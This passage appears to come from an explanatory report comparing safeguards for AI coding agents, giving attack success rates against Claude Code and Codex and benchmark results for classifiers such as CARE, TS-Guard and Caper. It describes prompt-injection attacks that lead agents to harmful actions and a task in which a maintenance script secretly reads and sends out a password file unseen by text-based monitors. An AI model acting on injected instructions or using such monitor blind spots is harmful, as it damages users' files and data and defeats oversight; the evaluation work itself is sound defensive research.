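| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The perfect score is little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Far more attacks succeeded against Codex, about 137 in Full Access mode and about 42 (5.83%) in Auto-review mode, so review and the sandbox together prevented roughly two-thirds of them. The final rates would still matter most to a developer choosing between the two products, but they differ mainly because of the models.

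Several details limit the comparison. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. It developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which might make them more effective against newer Claude models than against OpenAI's. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Ten attempts at one scenario are not independent tests, so 0 of 720 is weaker evidence than it would be if all 720 attacks were different.

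The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that an attack on Claude Code in auto mode succeeded in most of a small number of runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### Research classifiers on the same tasks

Researchers have proposed many other classifiers, but their published scores are hard to compare because each paper uses its own test cases. Wu and colleagues ran several classifiers on the same tasks when they tested Caper, their system that runs a command in isolation and shows its effects to an approver.

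Two of the classifiers date from 2026. CARE checks a command's syntax, the paths it names and where its parts came from. It then sends a language model any cases that its rules cannot settle. TS-Guard is a model that scores the risk of each proposed call from the request and the session history. Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode and a version of Claude Code in which Caper replaced auto mode's classifier.

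| Check | SABER: tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Does not apply |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

In the hidden-harm tasks, the project's own tool also destroys an unrelated file. These tasks are close to a worst case for any classifier that reads only the conversation and the command. TS-Guard blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the same command in 8.8% of the harmless versions, so its decisions did not distinguish the two. More tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard than with no check, possibly because its feedback changed what the agent did next.

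On SABER's more varied tasks, the text-based classifiers did somewhat better than no check, but harm still occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks. One task includes a script that is supposed to check the project's software packages but also reads a file of passwords and tries to send it out. The command that starts the script looks like routine maintenance, and the script's contents do not appear in the record of tool calls because the agent did not write it.

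The comparison between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code is the most informative, because both used the same agent, the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash, and the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Replacing the classifier with an approver that could examine a command's observed effects reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. The smaller gain on SABER suggests that hidden effects are only part of the problem in more varied work. Neither model is Anthropic's, so the figures reflect auto mode's design better than they reflect the product Anthropic's customers use.

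Wu and colleagues left Codex's Auto-review out of the comparison. Most of the harm in these tasks happens inside the project, where Codex's default sandbox allows actions without sending them to Auto-review.
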